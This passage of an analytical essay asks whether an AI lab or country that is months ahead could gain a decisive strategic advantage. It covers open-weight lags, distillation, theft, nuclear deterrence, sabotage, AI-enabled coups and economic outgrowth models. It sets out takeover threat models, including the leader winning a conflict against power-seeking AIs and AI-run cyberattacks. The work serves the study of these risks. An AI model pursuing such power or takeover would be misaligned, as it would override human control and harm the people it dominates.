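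This reply is convincing for a takeoff that lasts about a year, because a lab could get through a year on the chips and money it already has. Over a decade, the lab would have to keep buying chips from other companies, so Christiano's argument looks stronger.

### What closes a lead

Followers learn a lot from what leaders publish, and even from what they only demonstrate. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs built their own within months. Epoch estimates that one of these, DeepSeek-R1, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and speculates that o1 took ten times as many. Second attempts take less compute partly because the follower already knows that the approach works.

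Faster AI progress probably makes publication rarer, since secrets become more valuable. AI can help a follower work out and code the leader's new method much faster, but the follower still has to train a model with it, which Epoch says might take three months. At ten times the usual pace, the leader would make two and a half years of ordinary progress in those three months. Both projects would have reason to train more often, so this delay might shrink, but probably not tenfold. The cost of repeating an advance also falls faster when software improves faster, but only for followers that have the better software.

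A follower can also train its model on a better model's answers, which is usually called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with its Claude models. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens, or word fragments, of Claude's output. Epoch notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller model.

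How much the smaller model learns depends on its size and on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97% on a set of mathematics problems and 72% on a set of difficult science questions. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 94% and 62%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 84% and 34%. Distilled models may do worse on other tasks than on the benchmarks their developers had in mind. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can make up for having several times less compute, but not ten times less.

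Distillation becomes more valuable as models improve, because each copied model contains more progress. But followers can distill only models they can use. If leaders keep their best models in-house during takeoff, when followers most need distillation, followers will have only weaker models to distill.

Researchers who change employers carry knowledge both to and from the leading labs. Leading American labs can usually outbid the rest. According to Epoch, junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Job changes do less to spread knowledge as research accelerates, because people don't change jobs ten times as often when research goes ten times as fast. Their knowledge also goes out of date sooner, and as AI takes over the research, they may know less about how the latest model works.

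Theft can close a gap of any size at once. A faster takeoff makes each theft more valuable, as in the AI 2027 scenario, where one theft cuts the Chinese project's lag by two thirds. Kokotajlo expected successful spying to increase only slightly, since people and institutions would work much as before, but he was not very confident. AI can now do some of the hacking. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, without human help. It worked out the attacks from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

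It now seems risky to assume that theft will stay as slow as it is today, although a web browser on a test machine is much easier to attack than a well-guarded lab. Thieves also need to understand what they have stolen. Kokotajlo notes that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Stolen weights are useful sooner, though improving on them takes more skill.

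### What holds or widens a lead

Secrecy becomes more valuable as AI progress accelerates. Keeping a method secret for three months is about as hard in a fast takeoff as in a slow one, but it protects far more progress. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment are one example of such secrecy.

Security's effect on leads is harder to judge, because AI could help defenders find weaknesses before thieves do, or it could help the thieves more. But a lab needs time to install secure hardware, vet its staff and change how people work, so it would have to do much of this before takeoff begins. Strict security could also slow the lab's own research.

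Acceleration probably strengthens the advantage of having unreleased models more than any other. A lab can use a new model for research months before anyone else has access to it, and this head start is worth more the more the model speeds up research. In April 2026, Epoch thought the effect was perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected it to grow within a few years. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has about doubled suggests that it grew sooner than Epoch expected.

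Leaders also have far more compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Extra chips become more valuable as AI takes over research, because they can then run AI researchers as well as experiments. A follower with equally good software can make up for a shortage of chips more quickly when progress is fast, but it may not be able to keep its software as good as the leader's when it can run so few AI researchers.

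Money tends to go to whoever is ahead, which helps the leader hire staff and buy more chips. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed labs may be able to train their models directly on feedback from users. Revenue can't do much in a short takeoff, because new data centres take years to build, but it could widen a lead considerably over several years. The same is true of lobbying for rules that keep competitors out, which Kokotajlo lists among the ways leading companies protect their position.

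On balance, accelerating AI progress seems to help leaders that keep their best models to themselves, because people change jobs, publish papers and build data centres at roughly the same speed whatever AI can do. Theft is the main exception, and it could outweigh these other factors.

### The leading labs in November 2026

The best public models from several companies are very close in capability. Bogaart and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index on November 9, 2026. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

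Epoch AI gives OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 150. The best score therefore rose by about 1.6 points a month over those 15 months, so five points equal about three months of progress. But Anthropic held the top place alone for much less than three months. By November 17, OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had joined Fable 5.2 at the top, according to Epoch AI. Converting the difference between two scores on one day into months can greatly overstate a lead, because labs release models at intervals.

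Google was slightly further behind. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon a score of 166, the same as Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out about seven weeks earlier. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were tied for first at the time.

A small difference in score can still reflect a real difference in capability. Epoch's current method estimates the probability that one model is more capable than another. It gave GPT-6 Astra a 99% chance of being better than Fable 5.1, although their scores were only three points apart, and a 72% chance of being better than Opus 5.5. Other rankings order the models differently. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, cites October scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis of 58 for Opus 5.5 and 53 for GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon.

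Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was between them with 55. Moonshot had promised to release the model's weights, and no open-weight model had ever ranked so high.

### Open-weight models

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are useful for measuring leads because everyone can test them and the best ones come from followers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts back from the day a model's weights were released to the first day a public closed model had scored at least as high. The scores come from an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time.

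When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, the model matched Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because nobody had released a better open-weight model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

The lag in general ability is probably longer than three months. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, deliberately or not. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months.

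Testers have studied cybersecurity more closely than any other area. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, estimates that these models trail the frontier by four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a harder test, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests.

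In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached a similar estimate for GLM-5.3. Z.ai's own figures had looked much better. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one public benchmark. That benchmark covers one skill, finding known vulnerabilities, whereas Barry's estimate combines several benchmarks.

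Anthropic's experience with Claude Mythos Preview also fits a lag of several months. Mythos Preview was the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own, so in April 2026 Anthropic gave access only to trusted defenders. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. The restricted release gave defenders some time but did not keep the capability within one company for long.

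### The United States and China

Since the best open-weight models are Chinese, the lags above also roughly show how far China is behind, which is about three months on Raschka's measure and about six on CAISI's. The compute gap is much larger. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China.

The largest data centres differ even more. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with computing power equivalent to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

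China is making more of its own chips, but from a very low base. Epoch AI forecasts that Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, will fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. It expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from almost threefold to ninefold over the same period. Multiplied together, these forecasts imply that the total computing power of the chips Nvidia makes will fall from about 200 times Huawei's to about 100 times. Chinese labs have more compute than this suggests because they also import, smuggle and rent chips.

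Chinese labs are less far behind than their shortage of compute would suggest. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, a lab with a tenth of the chips should be about ten months behind. A lag of three to four months corresponds to a shortage of only 2 to 2.5 times, so followers seem to make up a factor of four or five in other ways. This fits Epoch's guess about distillation, although copied methods and benchmark preparation could also explain part of that factor.

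Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 shows the same thing for a single model. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained it with about an eleventh of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-5, though the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months after GPT-5 and scored 148, two points lower than GPT-5. Ordinary software progress of threefold a year would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 1.7 in that time.

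The measured lag depends on this copying, so it could easily grow. If American labs stopped releasing their best models, Chinese labs would lose the source of much of their training data, and their shortage of chips would matter more. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may already be widening.

### Whether lags have grown since 2024

The available measurements do not show a clear trend.

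| Date | Open-weight model | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days | Raschka |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days | Raschka |
| October 2025 | Average of the best | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| January to May 2026 | Average of the best | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days | Raschka |

The starting point is uncertain too. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, compared open and closed models on four benchmarks. By its reckoning, open models didn't catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo until Llama 3.1 405B, well over a year after GPT-3.5 Turbo came out. They then matched GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven and a half months after its release. That would mean the lag shrank a lot in 2024. *How far behind are open models?* finds that it was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

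In cybersecurity, the lag was six to ten months for most of 2025 and shrank to four to seven months in mid-2026. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported in December that the lag had "broadly held" since then. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot first offered in October, matched a model that Anthropic released in June.

Recent progress offers a small test of whether leads last when AI development speeds up. Epoch finds that the best models have improved faster since late 2024, and METR thinks that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled since October 2025. If lags shrank in proportion to the speedup, a doubling would have cut a lag of three or four months to six to nine weeks. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of 64 days would fit that, but Ergo's 175 days at release would not, and neither would the latest results in cybersecurity. Because the lags in the table already vary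 about twofold, they can't show whether doubling the pace of progress shortens leads. They also provide very little evidence about what would happen if progress became ten times as fast.

The capability gap can grow even if the lag stays steady. Epoch measured an average gap of about 7 points in October 2025 and 8 points in the first months of 2026, which is too small a change to count as a trend.

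### What public rankings miss

All these measurements use release dates, but a model can be useful for research before it is released. What matters for takeoff is the time between the leader's first use of a model and the follower's first use of an equally good one:

true lag = public lag + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release

Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro from October 23, twelve days before it released the weights, so the public lag was 52 days rather than 64. If Anthropic had used Fable 5.1 internally for two months before releasing it, and Moonshot had used its own model for two weeks, the true lag would be about 98 days. Neither company has published when its internal use began.

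If the leader waits longer to release its models, a growing lead can appear to shrink. If the leading lab kept every new model to itself for six months, followers would keep climbing the public rankings and might reach the top, while the leader's internal models moved further ahead. This is a practical problem in 2026 because, Axios reports, some American labs are slowing releases over security concerns while Chinese labs press ahead.

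Two labs with equally good public models may also speed up their research by different amounts. In October 2026, Google's best model tied with Anthropic's Fable 5.1, but Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration, while METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had about doubled. Part of the difference may come from Anthropic having models better than Fable 5.1, some of them unreleased.

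Chips also matter because a lab with seven times the compute can run seven times as many copies of an equally good AI researcher. A lab with less compute can partly make up for this if its model is cheaper to run. In AISI's network test, a run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2, but those are prices charged to customers, and a lab pays less to run its own model.

A modest difference in research speed soon becomes a lead. Suppose two labs start level and both increase their stock of chips fivefold a year. Software progress normally multiplies effective compute by another three each year, but AI makes that progress twice as fast at one lab and 1.3 times as fast at the other. After a year, the faster lab has 2.2 times as much effective compute as the slower one and is three months ahead.

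## How large a gap must be to be decisive

A lab that is three months ahead at today's pace of progress is still far from a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defines as one sufficient for "complete world domination". Lesser advantages are easily confused with it.

A company that sells most of the world's AI has market dominance, but it still has to obey the government of the country where it operates. A country with military superiority can win most battles and still not get its way. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told 80,000 Hours in November 2025 that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little leverage over Russia on the issues Russia cares about most, because Russia has nuclear weapons. The United States also lost to much weaker opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan.

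*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, describes a different kind of lead, an economic one that reinforces itself so strongly that the follower cannot restore the balance in time. Sytsma leaves open whether such a lead would bring political or military control.

No particular ratio of capabilities is enough for a decisive strategic advantage, because the term is defined by what the leader can do. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times the economic output of North Korea and still cannot force North Korea to give up what it values most. But a small advantage could be decisive if it allowed an attack that nobody could stop.

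An advantage also has to last long enough for the leader to use it. The United States was the only nuclear power for 49 months, from 1945 to 1949, and did not use its monopoly to dominate the Soviet Union. According to Winter-Levy, American leaders did not want to start another war and thought the public would not tolerate a surprise nuclear attack. So how large a gap must be to be decisive depends on what the leader is able and willing to do before its rivals catch up or respond.

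### Attack, defence and lag

In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model of conflict, takeoff time cancels out and the leader wins if

attack time < lag + defence time

In the model, an attack is any action that permanently takes away a rival's power unless the rival has prepared a defence. The model is about power-seeking AIs, but it can also apply to projects or governments that use AI.

Suppose the leader is three months ahead, and the follower needs two months to prepare a defence once its own AI is good enough. In the table, month 0 is when the leader can start preparing its attack.

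| | Lead is decisive | Lead is not decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Lag | 3 months | 3 months |
| Time to prepare the defence | 2 months | 2 months |
| Time to prepare the attack | 4 months | 6 months |
| Defence ready | Month 5 | Month 5 |
| Attack ready | Month 4 | Month 6 |

Two cases could have the same 316-fold capability gap, as in the earlier example of progress at ten times the ordinary pace, and differ only in attack time. The leader might be ready in month 4 if it can attack with equipment it already has, but it might miss its chance by a month if it first has to build something.

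If attacks take less time to prepare than defences, even a one-day lead is decisive in this model. If attacks take years and defences take weeks, a three-month lead hardly matters. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, the lag is months, attacks and defences take days, and the leader has at least a 92% chance of winning. In another, the lag is about half the attack time, the defence takes a tenth of the attack time, and the leader's chance is about 0.3%. Both examples illustrate the model and are not forecasts.

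The model probably exaggerates how much a lead is worth against governments. It assumes that the follower cannot start on a defence until its AI has caught up, but a government could disconnect networks or disperse its forces with the technology it already has. The leader would then have only as long as the government takes to notice the danger and respond, however far behind the government's AI is.

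More rivals also make domination harder, since the leader has to defeat all of them. If it has a 90% chance against each of five rivals, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of defeating all five is 59%. Uncertainty about who is ahead discourages attacks too, because a project that may be behind has more reason to defend itself. Labs that hide their best models add to this uncertainty.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the two sides do not bargain, arguing that the follower would have little reason to make concessions because the leader could accept them and attack later. A commenter on their draft suggests that AIs might be able to make agreements they cannot break. The same commenter expects more realistic models to favour the leader, because the leader could use its information and resources in many ways besides a single attack.

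### Cyber operations

Cyberattacks are probably the fastest route to power, because an attacker can prepare them without building anything. Finding a weakness and getting into a network might take days or months, so a three-month lead could be long enough.

Whether the attacker or the defender has the advantage depends partly on how much each invests. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and each side finds one at random. The defender has a 1% chance of having fixed the flaw that the attacker found. If the defender finds and fixes 90 flaws, that chance rises to 90%. But if the attacker also finds ten, the chance that the defender has fixed all ten is about one in three. More investment therefore helps the defender if the defender can find nearly every flaw, which may require AI almost as good as the attacker's.

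The main obstacle is that most damage from cyberattacks is temporary, because victims can restore backups, replace machines and disconnect important systems. A cyberattack alone is therefore unlikely to give anyone control of the world, but it could give the leader time to do something else. In the example above, the six-month attack fails because the defence is ready a month before the attack finishes. If the leader first sabotages the follower's training run and delays it by two months, the defence is not ready until month 7 and the attack succeeds.

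### New weapons and the time to build them

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could bring about a century of technological progress in less than a decade. New weapons might include bioweapons, drone swarms and weapons nobody has thought of yet. If the twentieth century had gone ten times as fast, only about 200 days would have separated the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb, and the Manhattan Project would have taken about three months from launch to the bombing of Hiroshima.

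At that speed, a three-month lead could be long enough to develop a new kind of weapon, but only if construction and testing also went ten times as fast. Forethought expects progress to speed up most in fields that rely on reasoning and simulation, and less where experiments are slow or expensive. The Manhattan Project needed huge plants to produce uranium and plutonium, and these would still have had to be built even if AI had done all the physics in a week.

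A leader therefore gains power fastest by making weapons in existing factories or by improving the software of existing weapons. An AI company has neither weapons factories nor an army, so it would probably need a government's help to do either.

### Nuclear deterrence

Even a country with much better weapons would have to worry about nuclear retaliation. A country has a second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack for it to strike back. Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe three ways to eliminate this capability: destroy all the weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the order to launch, or shoot down the missiles in flight.

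All three are very hard. Submarines hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, where radar is little use, and a single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads. Russia and China also move missiles on trucks, which they can hide under netting or among decoys. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may order them to retaliate if they conclude that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The United States has discussed spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a missile defence system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

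An attacker would also need to be nearly certain of success without being able to rehearse the attack. If it had an independent 99% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, it would still have about a 10% chance of missing at least one.

In one version of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the leader attacks only if the expected value of attacking is higher than that of leaving its rival alone. If it values victory at 100, peace at 50 and a failed attack at 40, it will attack when its chance of success is above 17%. If failure instead means nuclear retaliation, which it values at −1,000, the chance must be above 95%, so a 90% chance of destroying every submarine would not be enough.

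Military strategists disagree about the value of destroying only part of an enemy's arsenal. Many academics think that destroying 90% of it achieves little, because the rest could still devastate the attacker. American policy has long placed more value on limiting the damage, since losing two cities is very different from losing twenty.

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that deterrence has lasted mainly because disarming an opponent costs too much. By the mid-2030s, AI could make military equipment ten times cheaper to develop and produce, because much of the cost is engineering and administration. A country far ahead in AI could then afford radar satellites and underwater drones to track submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space. More accurate missiles would also allow smaller warheads. Pimpale thinks a first strike might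 then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, so leaders might be less reluctant to order one.

Pimpale illustrates the economics with a missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million. If AI reduces the interceptor's price a hundredfold, to $100,000, defending becomes cheaper than attacking. The tenfold reduction Pimpale forecasts would only make the two prices equal, and the attacker could still add cheap decoys.

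These projects would also take years, and rivals could see them. Winter-Levy is more concerned about AI that analyses information a country already collects, because it might suddenly locate mobile missiles without any visible change to warn their owner. In a fast takeoff, this could briefly leave a rival's weapons vulnerable without the rival knowing. The leader's government would still have to trust the AI, plan the attack and accept the risk of being wrong, all within a few months.

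*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues instead that countries without comparable AI will eventually lose their power, and that nuclear weapons only delay that loss. The argument may be right for a country that never catches up. But a country three months behind the leader needs its deterrent to work for only a few months, if it keeps developing AI along the same path. Nuclear deterrence is therefore strongest against the small leads that takeoff is supposed to make decisive.

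### Coalitions and sabotage

Rivals can act before the leader attacks. In the view that Kokotajlo set out to dispute, coalitions of slightly weaker projects restrain the leader. They could pool their chips and research, or refuse to sell the leader equipment. Almost every country depends on others for part of the chip supply chain, so a refusal could hurt the leader badly over several years. It would do much less harm within three months, because the leader could keep using the chips it already had.

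Sabotage is faster, and Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect great powers to use it to stop any rival that is close to building superintelligence on its own. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks their argument into claims, including that countries would launch cyberattacks on foreign data centres or even bomb chips and power supplies. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* recommends combining this deterrence with nonproliferation and more investment in American industry.

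Such threats work only if rivals know how far the leader has got. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* doubts that rivals would recognise the critical point before superintelligence arrives. A nuclear test is hard to hide, but a lab can use a much better model internally for months without announcing it. Pimpale adds that sabotage has to come early, because destroying a data centre achieves little once the leader has trained the AI it needs.

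Threatening sabotage could also start a war that nobody wants, particularly if a country overestimates its rival's progress. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and assurances instead. Fast progress makes either approach harder, because governments have less time to find out what is happening and agree on a response.

### Political influence and government control

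A project could also gain power by persuading people, or by making a government depend on it. Better AI could write more convincing messages, advise politicians and find arguments that work on particular people. A campaign could start within days, but turning public support into control usually takes an election or a change in the law. Rivals could use their own AI to answer the campaign, and people who suspected manipulation might stop listening. Winter-Levy describes the record of information operations against foreign governments as "extremely mixed", at least when the target has nuclear weapons and cares a lot about the issue.

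Influence over the project's own government may be more dangerous. Forethought suggests that a small group could stage a coup with AIs that obey only them and do the work of the government and the wider economy. A ruler normally needs many officials and soldiers to cooperate, and obedient AI could replace them. But the government would first have to use that AI widely, which would probably take years. By then, control of the government's AI might matter more than a three-month lead over another lab.

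The government might also take control of the project before the project is powerful enough to overthrow it. The government has police and soldiers, and the project depends on large data centres that it cannot move or hide. Forethought notes that a government would have strong national security reasons to intervene if a company's industrial power were growing rapidly. The company could lobby against intervention, go to court, or argue that disruption would badly damage the economy.

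If the government took over the leading company, it would control that company's lead. Officials could also combine several labs' chips and research. Small gaps between American labs would then matter less than the gap between the United States and China, which is roughly three to six months, judging by current models. A takeover might slow research while the labs reorganised, and could come too late if officials did not understand what the company had built.

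### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might be able to dominate without attacking anyone if its economy grew much larger than everyone else's combined. According to Forethought, the country or its trading bloc would have to start with more than half of world output and keep its technology from spreading.

The United States produces only about a quarter of world output, but a lead in AI could increase its share before growth becomes self-reinforcing. Forethought compares this with Britain's eightfold gain during the Industrial Revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce about 70% of the world total. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

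But no country makes everything it needs. If the United States suddenly stopped trading, it would have to recreate foreign technology such as the machines that make advanced chips. Forethought imagines that output might fall to a third everywhere, which would leave the American share of world output unchanged. The country could instead reduce trade gradually to avoid such a sharp fall. Its leaders might accept a temporary loss if the economy were doubling at least once a year.

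Preventing other countries from copying American technology looks much harder. AI could design a new robot in America, but most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere, so American companies could earn a lot by helping a German factory build it. That factory would then have the robot and much of the knowledge needed to make more. To stop this, the American government would have to ban many profitable sales.

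A commenter on Forethought's post expects less copying, because very few people would know the important secrets once AI did the research. The commenter thinks even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world with a head start of years, or maybe months, if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. The secrecy argument is a good one for research, but it applies less well to robots and other products that buyers can take apart.

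Members of a successful bloc might also turn on one another. If 51 of 100 equally rich people can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. People who foresee this might prefer never to form the bloc. A bloc with a shared ideology, or a single country whose government can stop its regions from breaking away, would face less of this risk.

Forethought also considers whether one company could do this. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, then more physical capital, such as factories and machines, than everyone else combined. The world has about $400 trillion of such capital. If the company started with $1 trillion and doubled it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months.

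With only a three-month lead, the company would have to double its capital about every ten days to pass $400 trillion before its rivals caught up. Forethought originally guessed that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AI matched people at all work. At that rate, the company would need almost nine years. Forethought now thinks growth could be considerably faster if a software intelligence explosion came first, but ten days is still a very short time to build factories and the machines that fill them.

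A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to take resources that nobody else owned. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the solar system would keep its advantage even after others had copied its technology. However, it would need to build a lot in space before others copied that technology.

### RAND's model of a decisive economic advantage

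Sytsma models two competing blocs and tracks the gaps between them in technology (how good a bloc's AI is), deployment (how much of the economy uses it) and hardware (the stock of chips and data centres that run it). Some versions of the model also track other capital, such as factories.

The model has three feedback loops. Better AI may help researchers build better AI, as in an intelligence explosion. Wider use of AI may provide experience that improves it, which leads to still wider use. And a richer bloc can buy more hardware, which lets it use more AI, learn faster and become richer still. Copying works in the opposite direction, and so does the leader's slower adoption as its markets fill up.

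When hardware is plentiful and the initial boost is over, the equations for the first two gaps are

change in technology gap = a × technology gap + b × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = c × technology gap + d × deployment gap

Each gap, in technology or deployment, is the logarithm of the ratio between the blocs. The number a is positive if the technology gap reinforces itself and negative if copying closes it, while d is always negative because followers tend to catch up in deployment. The number b measures how much the blocs learn from use, and c measures how strongly better technology increases use. The blocs converge if a + d < 0 and ad > bc.

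For example, suppose a and d are both −0.2. If b and c are both 0.1, then a × d is 0.04 and b × c is 0.01, so the gaps eventually shrink by about 10% a year. If b and c are both 0.3, then b × c is 0.09, and the gaps grow by about 10% a year. In the second case, neither gap would grow by itself, but each widens the other enough to outweigh the effect of copying.

A hardware shortage limits how fast the leader can deploy its AI. This helps the follower at first, but the leader can escape the limit if it spends enough of its extra income on chips. The shortage then protects the leader, because the follower cannot afford to keep up.

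Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different inputs. In each run, the leader received an outside boost lasting between three months and two years. The ranges in the table cover fast and slow investment.

| Length of the initial boost | Blocs converge | Income gap reaches 100-fold within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% | 39–46% |
| 6 months | 20–22% | 45–53% |
| 12 months | 20–21% | 46–57% |
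| 24 months | 20–22% | 58–62% |

In the remaining runs, the gap grew but did not reach 100-fold. At 100-fold, a leader spending 10% of its income on hardware would spend as much in one year as the follower's whole economy produced in ten.

A longer boost widens the gap but has almost no effect on whether the blocs converge, which depends on the feedback. A three-month boost is also different from a three-month lead in capability. Even at its strongest setting, it makes the leader's technology only about 1.3 times as good as the follower's.

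The high share of runs that diverge is largely due to Sytsma drawing a evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50. This makes a positive in about five eighths of the runs, and any positive value makes the blocs diverge. About 78% of the runs with positive a reach a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. The results therefore show what happens if AI progress reinforces the leader's advantage, but they are little evidence that it will.

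The upper limit of 0.50 comes from Forethought's estimates of a software intelligence explosion and Sytsma's assumption that a quarter of the leader's speed-up remains after copying and other spillovers. If followers can copy almost everything, a may be negative even while AI research accelerates. Forethought identifies this same uncertainty as the main obstacle to one country outgrowing the rest.

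The two analyses describe similar outcomes in different ways. If two blocs have equal populations, a 100-fold income gap gives the leader 99% of their combined output, as in Forethought's simplest case. Forethought's leader must start with over half of world output, while Sytsma's can start level with one rival and needs only a small boost. Sytsma's model leaves out alliances, so it cannot show whether several followers could together outgrow the leader.

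Both processes are slow compared with the leads labs have today. In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives a median of about ten years for a 100-fold gap to develop when AI progress reinforces itself, though the fastest runs take three. Without that feedback, the median is 14.5 years. The report's preface calls falling behind "essentially permanent", but its conclusion says that such an advantage need not be permanent. The conclusion seems more accurate, since Sytsma notes that the gap would eventually stop growing if catching up became easier as the gap widened.

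Sytsma also tests whether a follower can prevent a 100-fold gap by acting when the gap reaches fivefold. The stronger of two policies slows the leader's research and restricts its hardware. At full strength, it prevents the 100-fold gap in 93% of runs without self-reinforcing AI progress, but in only 12% of runs with it. Acting earlier raises the success rate in the latter runs to about 25%. A follower could impose such restrictions only if the leader depended on something the follower supplied, and the follower would have to use that influence while the gap still looked small.

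## What slowing down costs a leading project

A project that is three months ahead can spend part of that time on safety and still stay in front. It can test its latest model, protect it from thieves and work on alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. A six-week pause uses up six weeks of the lead at any takeoff speed, but AI improves much more in six weeks when research is fast, so the project gives up more progress by pausing.

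### A six-week pause with a three-month lead

If the leader stops improving its AI for six weeks and the follower carries on as before, the leader's advantage falls from three months of progress to about a month and a half. The capability gap, measured in orders of magnitude, also halves. The table uses the same round figure for the ordinary pace as before, tenfold growth in effective compute a year.

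| Pace of progress | Leader's effective compute ÷ follower's before the pause | After the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Three years in one | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| Ten years in one | 316 | 18 |

At the ordinary pace, the pause costs the leader a factor of 1.3. At ten times that pace, it costs a factor of 18.

The six weeks may also improve safety less, because people do much of the testing at their usual speed. At the ordinary pace, developers have a year to study their AI before its effective compute grows tenfold, but at ten times that pace they have about five weeks. If the leader slowed down enough to have a year again, a follower that kept the faster pace would catch up in just over three months.

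If nothing else changes, pausing before takeoff reduces a leader's advantage as much as pausing during it. A leader whose pause leaves it only six weeks ahead when progress becomes ten times as fast will have an 18-fold gap instead of a 316-fold one, whenever it paused. But an early pause leaves the leader more time to rebuild its lead.

Real rivals learn from the leader, so its pause eventually slows them too. Suppose the leader pauses for six weeks, and a follower learns of each advance three months after the leader makes it. For the first three months, the pause makes no difference to the follower, which is still copying earlier advances. Then it has nothing new to copy for six weeks.

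| Months since the pause began | Leader's advantage in months of progress, if the follower copies nothing | If half of the follower's progress comes from copying | If all of it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3 |

If half of the follower's progress comes from copying, the leader regains half of the time it gave up. At ten times the ordinary pace, the final gap would then be 75-fold rather than 18-fold. Theft of the leader's newest model during the pause would be a bigger problem, because it would erase the whole lead.

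### The two endings of AI 2027
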